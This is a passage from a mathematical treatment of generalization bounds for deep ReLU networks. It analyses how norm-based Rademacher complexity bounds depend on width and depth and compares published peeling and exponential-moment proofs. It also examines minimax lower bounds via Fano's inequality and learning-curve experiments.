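Let the last hidden layer have units with incoming weights $w_1,\dots,w_H$ and total entry-sum norm at most 1, and let the output weights $v_1,\dots,v_H$ also have entry-sum norm at most 1. The average product of the signs with the network's output is then at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^H|v_j|\,G(w_j)\;\le\;\max_j G(w_j)\;\le\;\sup_{\|w\|_1\le1}G(w) .$$

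The last expression involves only one unit, and a layer with a single unit attains it. Because ReLU is homogeneous, a unit's contribution is proportional to the norm of its incoming weights, so spreading the allowed norm over 50 or 50,000 units gives no larger value than putting it all into the best unit.

The next step removes the activation from this unit, at the cost of a factor of at most 2. What remains is a network with one output and one hidden layer fewer, so we can repeat the argument until only a linear function of the inputs is left. For networks whose norm product is at most $\pi$, this gives

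$$R\le2^{L+1}\,\pi\,\max_{i,j}|x_{ij}|\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2d)}{n}} .$$

The remaining logarithm contains the input dimension $d$ because the final linear step is the same as for the lasso. The hidden weights no longer appear in it, but in the running example this lowers the logarithmic factor only from 3.3 to 2.3, while the powers of 2 add a factor of more than a thousand.

A refined version of peeling avoids most of that cost. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* gives it for the row-sum norm, the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. If the product of these norms over the layers is at most $K$ and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, then

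$$R\le\frac{2K\sqrt{L+3+\log(d+1)}}{\sqrt n} .$$

For the running example, this is $8.4K/\sqrt n$ for any width. Such bounds carry over to our setting, up to constants or a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, by the earlier comparison between Rademacher complexity and effective noise.

Not every norm gives a bound that is independent of width. Neyshabur and colleagues take the $\ell_p$ norm of the weights entering each unit, then the $\ell_q$ norm of the results across units. Their peeling bound does not depend on the width when $1/p+1/q\ge1$. Some condition is necessary because a hidden unit with one outgoing weight of 1 can be replaced by 100 copies, each with an outgoing weight of $1/100$. This leaves the function unchanged, but the norm product may change. The table assumes that the original unit was the only one in its layer and that its outgoing weight was the only entry in the next matrix.

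| Norm of a layer | Norm product after copying | Width in the peeling bound |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-sum | × 100 | None |
| Frobenius | Unchanged | None |
| Row-sum | Unchanged | None |
| Largest Euclidean length of any unit's incoming weights | ÷ 10 | $\sqrt{\text{width}}$ for each hidden layer |

With the norm in the last row, making more copies brings the norm product as close to zero as we like without changing the function. Neyshabur and colleagues use this to show that networks with at least two hidden layers can produce any labels on arbitrarily many points even when the norm product is bounded. Bounding the product therefore gives no guarantee about prediction error unless we also limit the width.

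Lederer's $\sqrt{\text{width}}$ factor comes from the covering argument, not from the group constraint itself. A matrix's group norm is at least its Frobenius norm, so the table's width-free peeling bound for Frobenius norms also applies to networks with a group constraint. However, the original peeling bound is no improvement for the running example, because it replaces a factor of about 7 with one of about 1,000.

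### Where the two approaches cross

To compare counting with the entry-sum bound, ignore constants, depth and norms for the moment. For the running example with $n=10^6$, $P/n$ is about 0.028 and $\sqrt{\log(2P)/n}$ is about 0.0033, so the entry-sum bound is about eight times smaller. The two are equal when

$$n=\frac{P^2}{\log(2P)}\approx7\times10^7 .$$

With a billion observations, counting gives 0.00003 and the entry-sum bound gives 0.0001. Linear regression has the same changeover.

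Including the depth in the count, as $PL/n$, raises the crossing point to $7\times10^9$. If the entry-sum bound is $M\sqrt{\log(2P)/n}$ for a target of norm $M$, the crossing point falls by a factor of $M^2$, so $M=10$ lowers it from 70 million to 700,000.

If we again omit the depth factor, the two bounds cross at $n\approx P$ when $M\approx50$, and both equal 1 there. For a larger norm, the entry-sum bound is smaller only when both bounds exceed 1, so it has no useful advantage at any sample size. A norm of 50 is not large for this network. If $M$ is the product of the eleven matrices' norms, it reaches 50 when each matrix has an entry-sum norm of 1.43, and most of the matrices contain 2,500 weights. The parameter-counting bound is therefore the better choice when data are plentiful or norms are large, and the entry-sum bound is preferable only when the target has an unusually small norm.

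Zhan and Xia prove a version of the crossover for networks with one hidden layer of $k$ sigmoid units and a penalty on the outgoing weights. Up to constants that depend on the input dimension, their bound on the prediction error is

$$\frac{4C^2}{k}+\frac{\log n}{n}\min\{k,\sqrt n\} ,$$

where $C$ limits the Barron norm of the target, a measure of smoothness based on its Fourier transform. The estimation term grows with the number of units up to $\sqrt n$ and then stays constant, while the approximation term keeps falling.

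They conclude that larger networks have smaller errors. The theorem supports this for the upper bound, but not necessarily for the error itself. Even the bound need not fall steadily as the network grows. With $C=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and the unspecified constants set to 1, the bound is 0.121 at 66 units, rises to 0.132 at 100 units, and then falls towards 0.092.

### The norm may change with the width

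If the norm stays fixed, extra weights increase the bound only through the factor $\sqrt{\log(2P)}$. But a wider network may have a larger or smaller norm for the same target, and this difference can affect the bound far more than the logarithm does.

For a function that a narrow network already represents, widening cannot increase the smallest possible norm, because we can set all the new weights to zero. Widening may reduce this minimum if the additional units allow a more efficient representation. But a particular wide network can have a much larger norm than necessary. A common way to initialise ReLU networks is to draw each weight at random with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/w}$, where $w$ is the number of units feeding into the layer. If we widen the running example from 50 to 500 units per layer, $\sqrt{\log(2P)}$ grows by 19 per cent, but the norm product at initialisation grows by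 a factor of about $10^{15}$. The extra weights then greatly increase the bound, unless training or the penalty removes most of that norm.

Depending on the target, the norm may also have to grow if we use the extra width to approximate the target more closely. For the functions that Zhan and Xia consider, the approximating networks have outgoing weights with absolute sum at most $4C$ at every width, so the approximation improves without a larger norm bound. For general smooth functions, the approximation theorem in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* requires a growing norm. For example, with three inputs and a target assumed only to be bounded and Lipschitz, halving the guaranteed approximation error takes 16 times the row-sum norm product and about 11 times the width.

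The review also reports an experiment in which norms grew slowly. The experiment used tanh networks with two hidden layers to solve a differential equation in two dimensions, with no norm constraint and ten random initialisations per width. As the width increased from 16 to 512, the number of parameters grew 785.5-fold, but the median row-sum norm product grew only 3.83-fold. The median relative error fell from 1.34 to 0.10 per cent. A bound proportional to the number of parameters would have become hundreds of times larger. However, the data contained no noise and the networks were shallow. The experiment also measured the row-sum norm, which can stay small while the entry-sum norm grows. In a layer of 512 units with equal incoming weights, the entry-sum norm is 512 times the row-sum norm.

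## Accounting for depth

Taheri and colleagues changed the claim about depth in their abstract between versions. In the first version, from May 2020, they wrote that the prediction error "increases at most sub-linearly in the number of layers". In the 2021 journal version, they wrote that it "can even decrease" as the number of layers grows. They end the revised paper by advising practitioners to use many layers "to improve statistical accuracy".

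The two versions use different thresholds for $\lambda$ with the same estimator. For ReLU, the first threshold contains $\sqrt L$ and no other depth factor, which corresponds to bounding each layer's norm by 1. The second uses the fact that the norms of all layers add up to at most 1, which produces the additional factor $(2/L)^L$. This improvement is correct, but the guarantee is $2\lambda\kappa$, so a smaller $\lambda$ lowers it only if $\kappa$ does not grow enough to offset the reduction.

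### Undoing the normalisation

In the unit ball, the norms of the layers' weight matrices sum to at most 1. The running example has eleven matrices, so the product of their norms is at most $(1/11)^{11}$. If the input coordinates lie between $-1$ and 1, no network in the ball has an output larger than $3.5\times10^{-12}$. The effective noise is therefore small, because outputs this small cannot have a large average product with the noise.

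To represent a function of ordinary size, $\kappa$ has to undo the shrinkage. A function with smallest norm product $\pi$ needs $\kappa=(L+1)^{L+1}\pi$, so the two depth factors combine to

$$\kappa\left(\frac2L\right)^L=\pi\,2^L\,(L+1)\left(1+\frac1L\right)^L .$$

| $L$ | $(2/L)^L$ | $\kappa$ for $\pi=1$ | Product | Product without $2^L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 46,656 | 478 | 15 |
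| 10 | 0.00000010 | $2.9\times10^{11}$ | 29,200 | 28.5 |

For a fixed norm product, the bound therefore grows quickly with depth. It decreases only if we hold $\kappa$ fixed while adding layers, because the target functions then become smaller and there is less to estimate. With $\kappa=1$ and ten hidden layers, the target never exceeds $3.5\times10^{-12}$, so always predicting zero has an error of at most about $10^{-23}$.

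The last column of the table omits the powers of 2, which are an artefact of Taheri and colleagues' proof. Comparing two weight settings along the straight line between them, as we did when bounding the effective noise, replaces $2/L$ by $1/L$. This leaves a factor of roughly $e(L+1)$. The threshold already contained a factor of $\sqrt L$, so the bound grows like $L^{3/2}$.

Neyshabur and colleagues had already derived nearly the same formula in 2015 but interpreted it the opposite way. For networks whose weights have total entry-sum norm $s$, their depth factor is $(2s/(L+1))^{L+1}$. With $s=1$ it falls rapidly towards zero as layers are added, yet they concluded that "the complexity increases exponentially with the depth". The factor shrinks if the average norm per matrix is below $1/2$ and grows if it is above. This condition is missing from both papers' summaries.

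### The choice of normalisation does not matter

We can settle the question without any covering numbers. Let $z_1$ be the effective noise over all ReLU networks with norm product at most 1. Dividing these networks by $(L+1)^{L+1}$ gives exactly the functions in the unit ball of Taheri and colleagues. Their effective noise is therefore $z_1/(L+1)^{L+1}$, and multiplying it by $\kappa$ gives

$$\kappa\cdot\frac{z_1}{(L+1)^{L+1}}=\pi z_1 .$$

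Lederer lets each inner layer have norm up to 1 and penalises the norm of the last. The last layer then has norm $\pi$ and the effective noise is $z_1$, so their product is again $\pi z_1$. With the best choice of $\lambda$, both estimators have the same guarantee, $2\pi z_1$ plus the approximation error. By the identity, the stricter total budget raises the norm of the last layer by the same factor as it lowers the effective noise, although Lederer describes the depth factor under that budget as "exponentially decreasing in the depth".

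Adding a hidden layer to a network that already has one cannot lower $z_1$ either. For any given noise, the largest noise average comes from a network whose last matrix uses a single hidden unit, as in the argument that removed the width. That unit's value is never negative, so an additional layer with one unit and one weight of 1 passes it on unchanged, without increasing the norm product. A network with $L+1$ hidden layers can therefore attain every noise average that one with $L$ can. At a fixed norm product, extra depth leaves the threshold for $\lambda$ the same or raises it.

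The published depth factors differ, then, because their proofs are more or less wasteful bounds on the same quantity.

### From an exponential to a square root

In the peeling proof, each hidden layer multiplies the bound by 2, which gives a total factor of $2^L$. The 2 comes from taking the activation out of an absolute value, and in general we can't avoid it if we bound the Rademacher complexity layer by layer.

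Adding a layer can increase the Rademacher complexity itself, as well as the bound on it. Neyshabur and colleagues give an example with three observations and a small class of functions. Taking all weighted sums of its members with total weight at most 1, and then applying a ReLU, raises the Rademacher complexity from $12/16$ to $13/16$, an increase of 8 per cent, whereas the proof allows for 100 per cent. They conclude that no induction of this type could avoid an exponential dependence on depth for ReLU networks.

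Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, avoided it by applying the induction to a different quantity. They peel the layers inside an exponential, so that the factors of 2 end up inside a logarithm. Their proof uses random signs, but it also works for noise that is symmetric around zero. Write

$$S=\sup_{\pi(g)\le1}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\,g(x_i)\Big| ,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad z_1=\frac{2S}{n} .$$

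1. For every $\theta>0$, Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb{E}S\le\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}e^{\theta S}$.
2. Removing a hidden layer inside the exponential at most doubles the expectation. The doubling comes from the inequality $e^{|t|}\le e^t+e^{-t}$, which replaces the absolute value by two terms with the same expectation.
3. After all $L$ hidden layers, only the inputs remain:
$$\mathbb{E}e^{\theta S}\le2^L\;\mathbb{E}\exp\Big(\theta\max_j\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n u_ix_{ij}\Big|\Big) .$$
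4. The maximum over $d$ coordinates is the one from the lasso. If $\nu$ is the largest root-mean-square size of any input coordinate, the expectation on the right is at most $2d\,e^{\theta^2\sigma^2\nu^2n/2}$.
5. Taking the logarithm turns $2^L$ into $L\log2$. Choosing the best $\theta$ then gives
$$\mathbb{E}z_1\le2\sigma\nu\sqrt{\frac{2\big(L\log2+\log(2d)\big)}{n}} .$$

The second step requires random signs, which symmetric noise provides because it is a random sign times a magnitude. The magnitude can move inside a ReLU, because $|u_i|\max\{0,t\}=\max\{0,|u_i|t\}$, so it can remain a factor on the inputs until step 4. If the noise is not symmetric, subtracting an independent copy makes it symmetric and multiplies the bound by $\sqrt2$.

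The exponential moment also controls the probability of large values. For symmetric noise, $\lambda$ exceeds the effective noise with probability at least $1-t$ if

$$\lambda\ge2\sigma\nu\sqrt{\frac{2\log\big(2^{L+1}d/t\big)}{n}} .$$

This is the lasso's threshold with $2^Ld$ coefficients in place of $d$. The running example behaves like a linear regression with 102,400 coefficients instead of 100, which raises the bound on the expected effective noise by about 50 per cent. With 100 hidden layers, the bound would be 3.8 times that of the lasso. The threshold doesn't include the number of weights or a logarithm of $n$, and it holds at every sample size.

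The following table compares the depth factor from each proof for networks with norm product 1, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Proof | Depth factor | At $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues, first version | $(L+1)^{L+1}\sqrt L$ | $9\times10^{11}$ |
| Taheri and colleagues, revision | $2^L(L+1)(1+1/L)^L\sqrt L$ | 92,000 |
| The same with the straight-line argument | $(L+1)(1+1/L)^L\sqrt L$ | 90 |
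| Covering each layer separately | $L^{3/2}$ | 32 |
| Peeling, Neyshabur and colleagues | $2^L$ | 1,024 |
| Peeling inside an exponential, Golowich and colleagues | $\sqrt L$ | 3.2 |

The exponential argument establishes the $\sqrt L$ in Lederer's threshold, which his own covering proof does not, and gives smaller logarithms. Covering proofs often give $L^{3/2}$. Golowich and colleagues point out that an influential bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which multiplies the layers' operator norms, also grows at least like $L^{3/2}$.

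The exponential technique has lasted: the 2026 review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* still relies on it for its norm-based bounds.

### Whether the square root is necessary

We know that $z_1$ does not fall with depth and that it grows at most like $\sqrt L$. It is less clear whether $z_1$ grows without bound as $L$ increases.

Golowich and colleagues argue that a satisfactory theory should sometimes give bounds that don't depend on depth. For example, suppose a network's first layer has one unit, and each later layer multiplies by a single positive number before applying a ReLU. The network computes $\max\{0,w^\top x\}$ times a constant, however many layers it has. If the norm product stays the same, the class of such networks is no richer at depth 1,000 than at depth 1, but the $\sqrt L$ bound still grows with depth.

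They prove a depth-free bound by showing that deep networks with bounded norms must resemble this example somewhere. The Frobenius norm of a matrix exceeds its operator norm unless the matrix has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. If the product of the Frobenius norms stays bounded over many layers while the product of the operator norms stays away from zero, at least one early matrix must be close to rank 1. Replacing it by a matrix of rank 1 hardly changes the output. That layer then passes on only a single number, so the layers above it compute a function of one variable with limited slope, which adds little complexity.

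Removing the dependence on depth slows the rate. For norm products of moderate size, the depth-free bound falls like $n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms, instead of $\sqrt{L/n}$. At $n=10{,}000$, it would be the smaller bound only for networks with more than 100 layers, or more than about 2,800 once we include its factor $(\log n)^{3/4}$ and set the unspecified constants to 1.

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, keeps the rate $n^{-1/2}$ and often removes the depth factor as well. He applies the exponential argument to successive blocks of layers rather than to the whole network at once. For each layer, let $r_l$ be the ratio of the limit on its operator norm to the limit on its Frobenius norm. With Frobenius limits whose product is 1 and inputs of Euclidean length at most 1, his bound on the Rademacher complexity is

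$$\frac{15}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1+r_0+r_0r_1+\dots+r_0r_1\cdots r_{L-1}} .$$

If every ratio is 1, the sum is $L+1$ and the bound again contains the square root of the depth. If the ratios are smaller, the sum converges. A 50 × 50 matrix of independent standard normal weights has an operator norm of about 14 and a Frobenius norm of about 50, so its ratio is 0.28. If the norm limits for every layer have this ratio, the sum never exceeds 1.4 at any depth.

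Sellke describes his bound as never worse than that of Golowich and colleagues, but this holds only for the growth rates, not the constants. In the same setting, their bound is $\big(\sqrt{2(L+1)\log2}+1\big)/\sqrt n$, or $4.9/\sqrt n$ for the running example, while Sellke's is about $18/\sqrt n$. Sellke's bound becomes the smaller of the two at around 200 layers.

The refinement also does not help if we constrain only the entry sum, because this allows matrices with a single nonzero weight, which have ratio 1. For the refinement to help, we would also need to limit the operator norms.

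Depth makes almost no difference when there is only one input variable. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, study networks of unlimited width whose hidden layers have row-sum norm at most 1. For ReLU networks with a single input, they prove that the functions at every depth lie in the corresponding one-hidden-layer class, enlarged by a constant that does not depend on depth. They call this depth saturation. An entry-sum constraint is stricter than a row-sum constraint, so $z_1$ cannot grow without limit in this case either. For several inputs, their upper bounds on complexity still increase with depth, though in many cases only mildly.

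Known lower bounds do not rule out an upper bound without a depth factor. Golowich and colleagues show that dependence on the product of the norms is generally unavoidable, but their lower bound for Frobenius norms has no separate factor for depth. It also requires an unusual activation when the network has more than one layer. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) derives a lower bound for ordinary ReLU networks from the linear functions in the class. Because the class contains linear functions at every depth, a lower bound based on them can show that the complexity does not vanish, but not that it increases with depth.

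Other work limits how far the weights move from their random starting values instead of limiting their norms. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) bounds the complexity near initialisation without an explicit dependence on $L$, where earlier analyses had a factor of $e^{O(L)}$. That result concerns classification by gradient descent, so it does not provide a threshold for penalised least squares.

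### A deeper network may need a larger norm

Even with a perfect bound on $z_1$, the guarantee $2\pi z_1$ depends on how $\pi$ changes as we add layers. The smallest norm product with which a network can represent the fixed target $g^*$ may change with depth.

In a short discussion of weight initialisation, Lederer argues that rescaling every inner layer to norm 1 does not make the last layer's norm exponentially large in the depth, though he grants that the opposite view is intuitive. The best weights change with the depth while the data-generating process does not, so he expects the last layer's norm to be about the same for $L$ and $L-1$ layers. He concludes that his bounds "indeed depend on the network depth as advertised".

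To test the argument, suppose a network represents the target and we add a layer that only passes values on. If the target is never negative, one extra unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 is enough. The entry-sum norm of the new matrix is 1, so the norm product does not change, and Lederer is right. But a layer that passes on $k$ values needs a $k\times k$ identity matrix, whose entry-sum norm is $k$. Copying all 50 units of a hidden layer in the running example therefore multiplies the norm product by 50.

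We can usually pass on fewer values. Any output is the difference of two non-negative sums, one with the positive weights of the last matrix and one with the negative weights. We need to pass only these two sums through the extra layers, so each extra layer contributes a factor of at most 2, and the bound on the total factor still grows exponentially with the number of extra layers. Could a better-designed network avoid this growth?

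It cannot, if the target takes both signs. Suppose that a ReLU network of any width has the value $a>0$ at one input and $-b<0$ at another, and that all input coordinates lie between $-1$ and 1. Then

$$\pi\ge2^{L+1}\sqrt{ab} .$$

To prove this, we rescale the network so that every matrix has entry-sum norm 1, which divides the network's outputs by $\pi$. We then record each hidden unit's values at the two inputs as a point in the plane. For two units with points $(p,q)$ and $(p',q')$, we define the area as $|pq'-p'q|$, which is zero if one point is a multiple of the other.

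In the first hidden layer, two units with total incoming weights $s$ and $s'$ have an area of at most $ss'$, which is at most $1/4$ because $s+s'\le1$. In each later layer, a unit's point is $s$ times a weighted combination of the points below, followed by the ReLU. The ReLU does not enlarge the largest possible area, because when it sets a negative coordinate to zero, we can reach a point at least as far along the same axis by reducing the negative weights in the combination. The largest area therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 4 per layer. At the output, the positive and negative parts of the last matrix split its norm in the same way, which contributes another factor of $1/4$. Hence $ab/\pi^2\le4^{-(L+1)}$, as claimed.

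The simplest example is $g^*(x)=x_1$, whose smallest norm product is exactly $2^{L+1}$, which is 4 with one hidden layer and 2,048 with ten. Lederer's expectation therefore holds for targets with a constant sign but fails for all others when we measure size by the entry-sum norm.

The growth affects the fitted network as well as the guarantee. Suppose the network in the running example has depth ten and is fitted to 10,000 observations, with input coordinates equal to 1 or $-1$ and a target and noise that both have mean square 1. With a failure probability of 5 per cent, the threshold above gives $\lambda\approx0.11$. The zero network has a penalised criterion of about 2, and the fitted network's cannot be larger, so its norm product is at most about 18. The inequality then limits $\sqrt{ab}$ to 0.009. If the fitted network reaches 1 at some input, it cannot fall below about $-0.0001$ at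 any other, so this depth and penalty nearly force the fit to have a single sign.

There are two simple remedies. The first applies if we know a number $c$ such that $g^*+c$ is nonnegative at the observed inputs. We can then add $c$ to all the responses, fit the network, and subtract $c$ from its outputs. If one input coordinate always equals 1, the network can represent the constant $c$, and adding layers does not worsen the error bound.

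The second remedy is to measure size by the row-sum norm. An identity matrix of any size has row-sum norm 1, so a hidden layer can pass on all its values without increasing the product of the norms. The exponential argument uses only the row sums of the matrices, so the threshold for $\lambda$ stays the same if we penalise the product of the row-sum norms instead. For a target that some network represents, the resulting error bound grows at most like the square root of the depth.

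The ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty, which sums the absolute values of all the weights, is also less sensitive to depth. For $g^*(x)=x_1$ the smallest sum is $2(L+1)$, which is 4 with one hidden layer and 22 with ten. The exponential growth is therefore a problem for the estimators in the theory and has little bearing on the $\ell_1$ penalties that people use in practice.

Neyshabur and colleagues claim that exponential growth with depth is unavoidable, but the lower bound they base this on has a gap. They construct a network with one hidden layer that can reproduce any pattern of labels $+1$ and $-1$, and deepen it by adding layers with a single unit and weight 1. A single ReLU unit turns every negative output into zero, so the deeper network can no longer produce the label $-1$. The construction can be repaired by using two units in each added layer, one to carry the positive part of the output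 and one to carry the negative part, which gives each of these layers an entry-sum norm of 2. The sample size implied by the repaired construction still grows exponentially with depth, but only if the average norm per matrix exceeds 2.

### Whether depth helps

Theorists disagree widely about how these bounds depend on depth, and much of the disagreement is about what to hold fixed. *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow* (2025) observes that norm-based bounds suggest linear, polynomial or even milder dependence on depth, according to the complexity measure used. Taheri and colleagues' advice to add layers for statistical accuracy assumes a fixed $\kappa$, so it has no support if we hold the norm product fixed instead. The opposite warning, that depth is exponentially harmful, depends on large layer norms or on a proof that gives an unnecessarily loose bound.

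Any benefit from depth must then come from the approximation error or from a smaller norm product for the target. The standard examples of the power of depth do not reduce the norm product. A few ReLU units can compute a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it ten times in succession takes ten small hidden layers and produces 512 peaks, far more than a shallow network of similar size could produce. But the result has slopes of 1,024, and the slope in one variable cannot exceed the norm product, so $\pi$ must be at least 1,024.

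Nakhleh and Nowak show that a deep ReLU network cannot oscillate rapidly along any direction of the input space, whatever the number of inputs, if its hidden layers have row-sum norm at most 1 and its last layer is bounded. Many results that separate deep from shallow networks therefore depend on enlarging the signal through successive layers, rather than on the repeated use of the activation. A parameter count does not reflect this enlargement, but a penalty on the norm product fully accounts for it.

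## Checking how fast the error falls with more data

Halving the error takes four times as much data at the slow rate, $1/\sqrt n$, and twice as much at the fast rate, $1/n$. The entry-sum bounds so far all have the slow rate, but an upper bound can't show that the error falls that slowly. In the regression with one coefficient, for example, the bound fell like $1/\sqrt n$ while the error fell like $1/n$. To rule out a faster rate, we need a lower bound, a proof that no method can do better.

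### A limit for every estimator

Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How Many Samples Are Needed to Train a Deep Neural Network?*, proved such a bound for ReLU networks. In their model the input coordinates are independent standard normal variables, the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and the data-generating function is itself a network with $L$ hidden layers. The entry-sum norms of $W^1,\dots,W^L$ add up to at most a budget $v$, and the weights entering each unit of the first hidden layer have absolute values that sum to at most 1. For every estimator $\hat g$, some network in this class then satisfies

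$$\mathbb{E}\big(\hat g(x)-g^*(x)\big)^2\;\ge\; c\,V\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}},\qquad V=\Big(\frac vL\Big)^L ,$$

where $x$ is a new input and $c$ is proportional to $\sigma$. The factor $V$ is the largest norm product that the budget allows, so it depends on depth in the same way as before. "Every estimator" includes methods that know $v$ and $\sigma$ and have unlimited computing power.

Golestaneh and colleagues present this as matching the upper bound of Taheri and colleagues. For standard normal inputs, however, that upper bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$, which comes from the length of the input vectors. The threshold obtained by peeling inside an exponential is a closer match.

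### The packing and Fano's inequality

The proof constructs many networks that are far enough apart to matter, yet so similar that $n$ noisy observations can't tell them apart. Choose a set $S$ of $m$ input coordinates and let

$$g_S(x)=\frac Vm\sum_{k\in S}\max\{0,x_k\} .$$

A network in the class can compute this function. Its first layer has one unit for each chosen coordinate. The matrix $W^1$ adds these units up with weights $v/(Lm)$, and each later matrix multiplies the single result by $v/L$. Nothing is ever negative, so the later activations change nothing. (The paper's own illustration carries all $m$ values through every layer on diagonal matrices. That spreads the budget too thinly and makes the coefficients smaller by a factor of $m^{L-1}$. Adding the values up at once avoids the loss.)

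If two sets differ in $h$ coordinates, half from each set, the expected squared distance between their functions is $0.34\,hV^2/m^2$, where 0.34 is the variance of $\max\{0,x_k\}$. By a combinatorial lemma, if $m\le d/10$, there are at least $\sqrt{\binom dm}$ sets of which any two differ in at least $m/5$ coordinates, so the logarithm of their number is at least $\frac m2\log(d/m)$. Two sets differ in at most $2m$ coordinates, so all the squared distances lie between $0.068\,V^2/m$ and $0.68\,V^2/m$.

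Now pick one of these sets at random and generate the data from its function. An estimator that is closer to the true function than half the smallest distance would reveal which set we picked. Fano's inequality limits how often that can happen:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong set})\;\ge\;1-\frac{I+\log2}{\log(\text{number of sets})} .$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the data reveal about the set. For normal noise, $I$ is at most $n/(2\sigma^2)$ times the largest squared distance, or $0.34\,nV^2/(\sigma^2m)$.

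Increasing $m$ makes the functions more numerous and harder to distinguish, but it also brings them closer together, so a wrong choice costs less. The best lower bound comes from the smallest $m$ for which identification still fails about half the time:

$$m\approx1.2\,\frac V\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{\log(d/m)}} .$$

The expected squared error is then at least about $0.007\,\sigma V\sqrt{\log(d/m)/n}$. Golestaneh and colleagues have $\log d$ in place of $\log(d/m)$. The two logarithms differ by a factor of at most 2 if $m\le\sqrt d$, but $\log d$ cannot replace $\log(d/m)$ when $d$ is large and $m$ is close to $d/10$.

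### The input dimension has to grow with the sample

The combinatorial lemma needs $m\le d/10$, and $m$ grows like $V\sqrt n/\sigma$. Combining the two gives a condition that the theorem does not spell out:

$$d\;\ge\;8\,\frac V\sigma\sqrt n ,\quad\text{approximately.}$$

Golestaneh and colleagues require only that the number of inputs, $d$, be "large enough", and suggest at least 10. With $V=\sigma=1$, the argument needs nearly 800 inputs at $n=10{,}000$ observations and nearly 8,000 at a million. With the running example's 100 inputs, it fails beyond about 150 observations.

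A better proof could improve the constant 8 but couldn't remove the condition. All the functions $g_S$ are linear combinations of the same $d$ features $\max\{0,x_k\}$. Once $n$ is well above $d$, ordinary least squares on these features has an error of about $\sigma^2d/n$. This error is below $\sigma V/\sqrt n$ when $d<V\sqrt n/\sigma$, so if $d$ is fixed and $n$ grows, these networks can eventually be learned faster than the slow rate.

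For a fixed architecture, the error falls like $1/n$, up to a logarithmic factor. Deng and colleagues prove this for least squares over ReLU networks with bounded weights, bounded outputs and normal noise, when the inputs come from a bounded region. Their upper bound has order $D\log n/n$, where $D$ is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. They also prove that no estimator can have a worst-case error below about $\sigma^2D/n$ as $n$ grows. If we give the running example shifts, $D$ is $28{,}051-500=27{,}551$, so this lower bound would be about $0.028\,\sigma^2$ at a million observations.

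The two lower bounds don't conflict, because one applies to a fixed network as $n$ grows and the other requires $d$ to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt n$. Which one is relevant depends on the data. The slow rate can be unavoidable with thousands of inputs and tens of thousands of observations, but not with eight inputs.

The slow $1/\sqrt n$ rate comes from having many inputs and only a norm constraint, so it is not specific to deep learning. The hard functions in Golestaneh and colleagues' proof make little use of the network's structure. If we replace $\max\{0,x_k\}$ by $x_k$, the same argument gives the same rate for linear regression with a bounded sum of absolute coefficients, as in the lasso. Golestaneh and colleagues instead contrast $1/\sqrt n$ for deep learning with $1/n$ for classical methods such as linear regression, and see their proof as support for the belief that deep learning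 needs more data.

### Fitted learning curves

Golestaneh and colleagues also trained networks on growing samples, adding 500 images or 200 housing records at a time, and measured the error on test data. The images included CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

| Data | Largest training sample | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | One and four hidden layers of 128 units; a convolutional network |
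| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | One and three hidden layers of 100 units; a convolutional network |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | One hidden layer of 1,000 units; a convolutional network |
| California housing prices | 15,000 | Five hidden layers of 300 units |

They fitted two curves to each set of test errors by least squares, $c_1+\alpha/\sqrt n$ and $c_2+\beta/n$, with all four constants positive. The first curve fitted better in all nine cases.

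This is fair evidence that the errors did not fall like $1/n$ over the range of the experiments. It is much weaker evidence that they fell like $1/\sqrt n$, because only these two rates were compared. Suppose the true error after $k$ steps of 500 images were $0.1+k^{-0.7}$. Over the 120 steps up to 60,000 images, the sum of squared residuals would still be about 40 per cent smaller for the $1/\sqrt n$ curve than for the $1/n$ curve. The $1/\sqrt n$ curve would also fit better if the exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.7. Fitting the exponent as a third constant would have been more informative.

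The samples were also too small to show whether the rate changes with more data. Even the smallest fully connected network, with one hidden layer of 100 units on Fashion-MNIST, has 79,400 weights, and the housing network has about 363,000. Each of these networks had more weights than training examples, so the experiments could not reach the range where a parameter count predicts a rate of $1/n$.

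More fundamentally, the theorem concerns the worst target at each sample size $n$. As $n$ grows, these hard functions involve more coordinates, each with a smaller coefficient. A learning curve follows one fixed target, for which the error can fall faster than in the worst case. The housing data also have only eight inputs, too few to construct the hard functions at any sample size, and the image experiments measure a classification loss (cross-entropy) instead of squared error. The curves therefore neither confirm nor contradict the lower bound.

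### How fast rates arise

The proof of the oracle inequality gave a slow rate because it did not use the curvature of the squared loss. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* shows how to use it when the data are bounded. Write $e(g)=\mathbb{E}(g(x)-g^*(x))^2$ for the squared error at new inputs. The extra loss of $g$ on one observation is

$$(y-g)^2-(y-g^*)^2=(g^*-g)(2y-g-g^*) .$$

The mean of the extra loss is exactly $e(g)$, a step that uses the curvature of the squared loss. If the responses and all the functions lie between $-B$ and $B$, the second factor is at most $4B$ in absolute value, so the variance of the extra loss is at most $16B^2e(g)$. The average extra loss over $n$ observations therefore fluctuates by at most about $4B\sqrt{e(g)/n}$, which shrinks as $g$ approaches $g^*$.

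Leaving out constants, the largest fluctuation among functions with $e(g)\le r$ is about $4B\sqrt{rH/n}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the class at a suitable radius.

- If we ignore where the fitted function lies, we have to allow for the largest possible $r$, which is $4B^2$. The bound is then $8B^2\sqrt{H/n}$, the slow rate.
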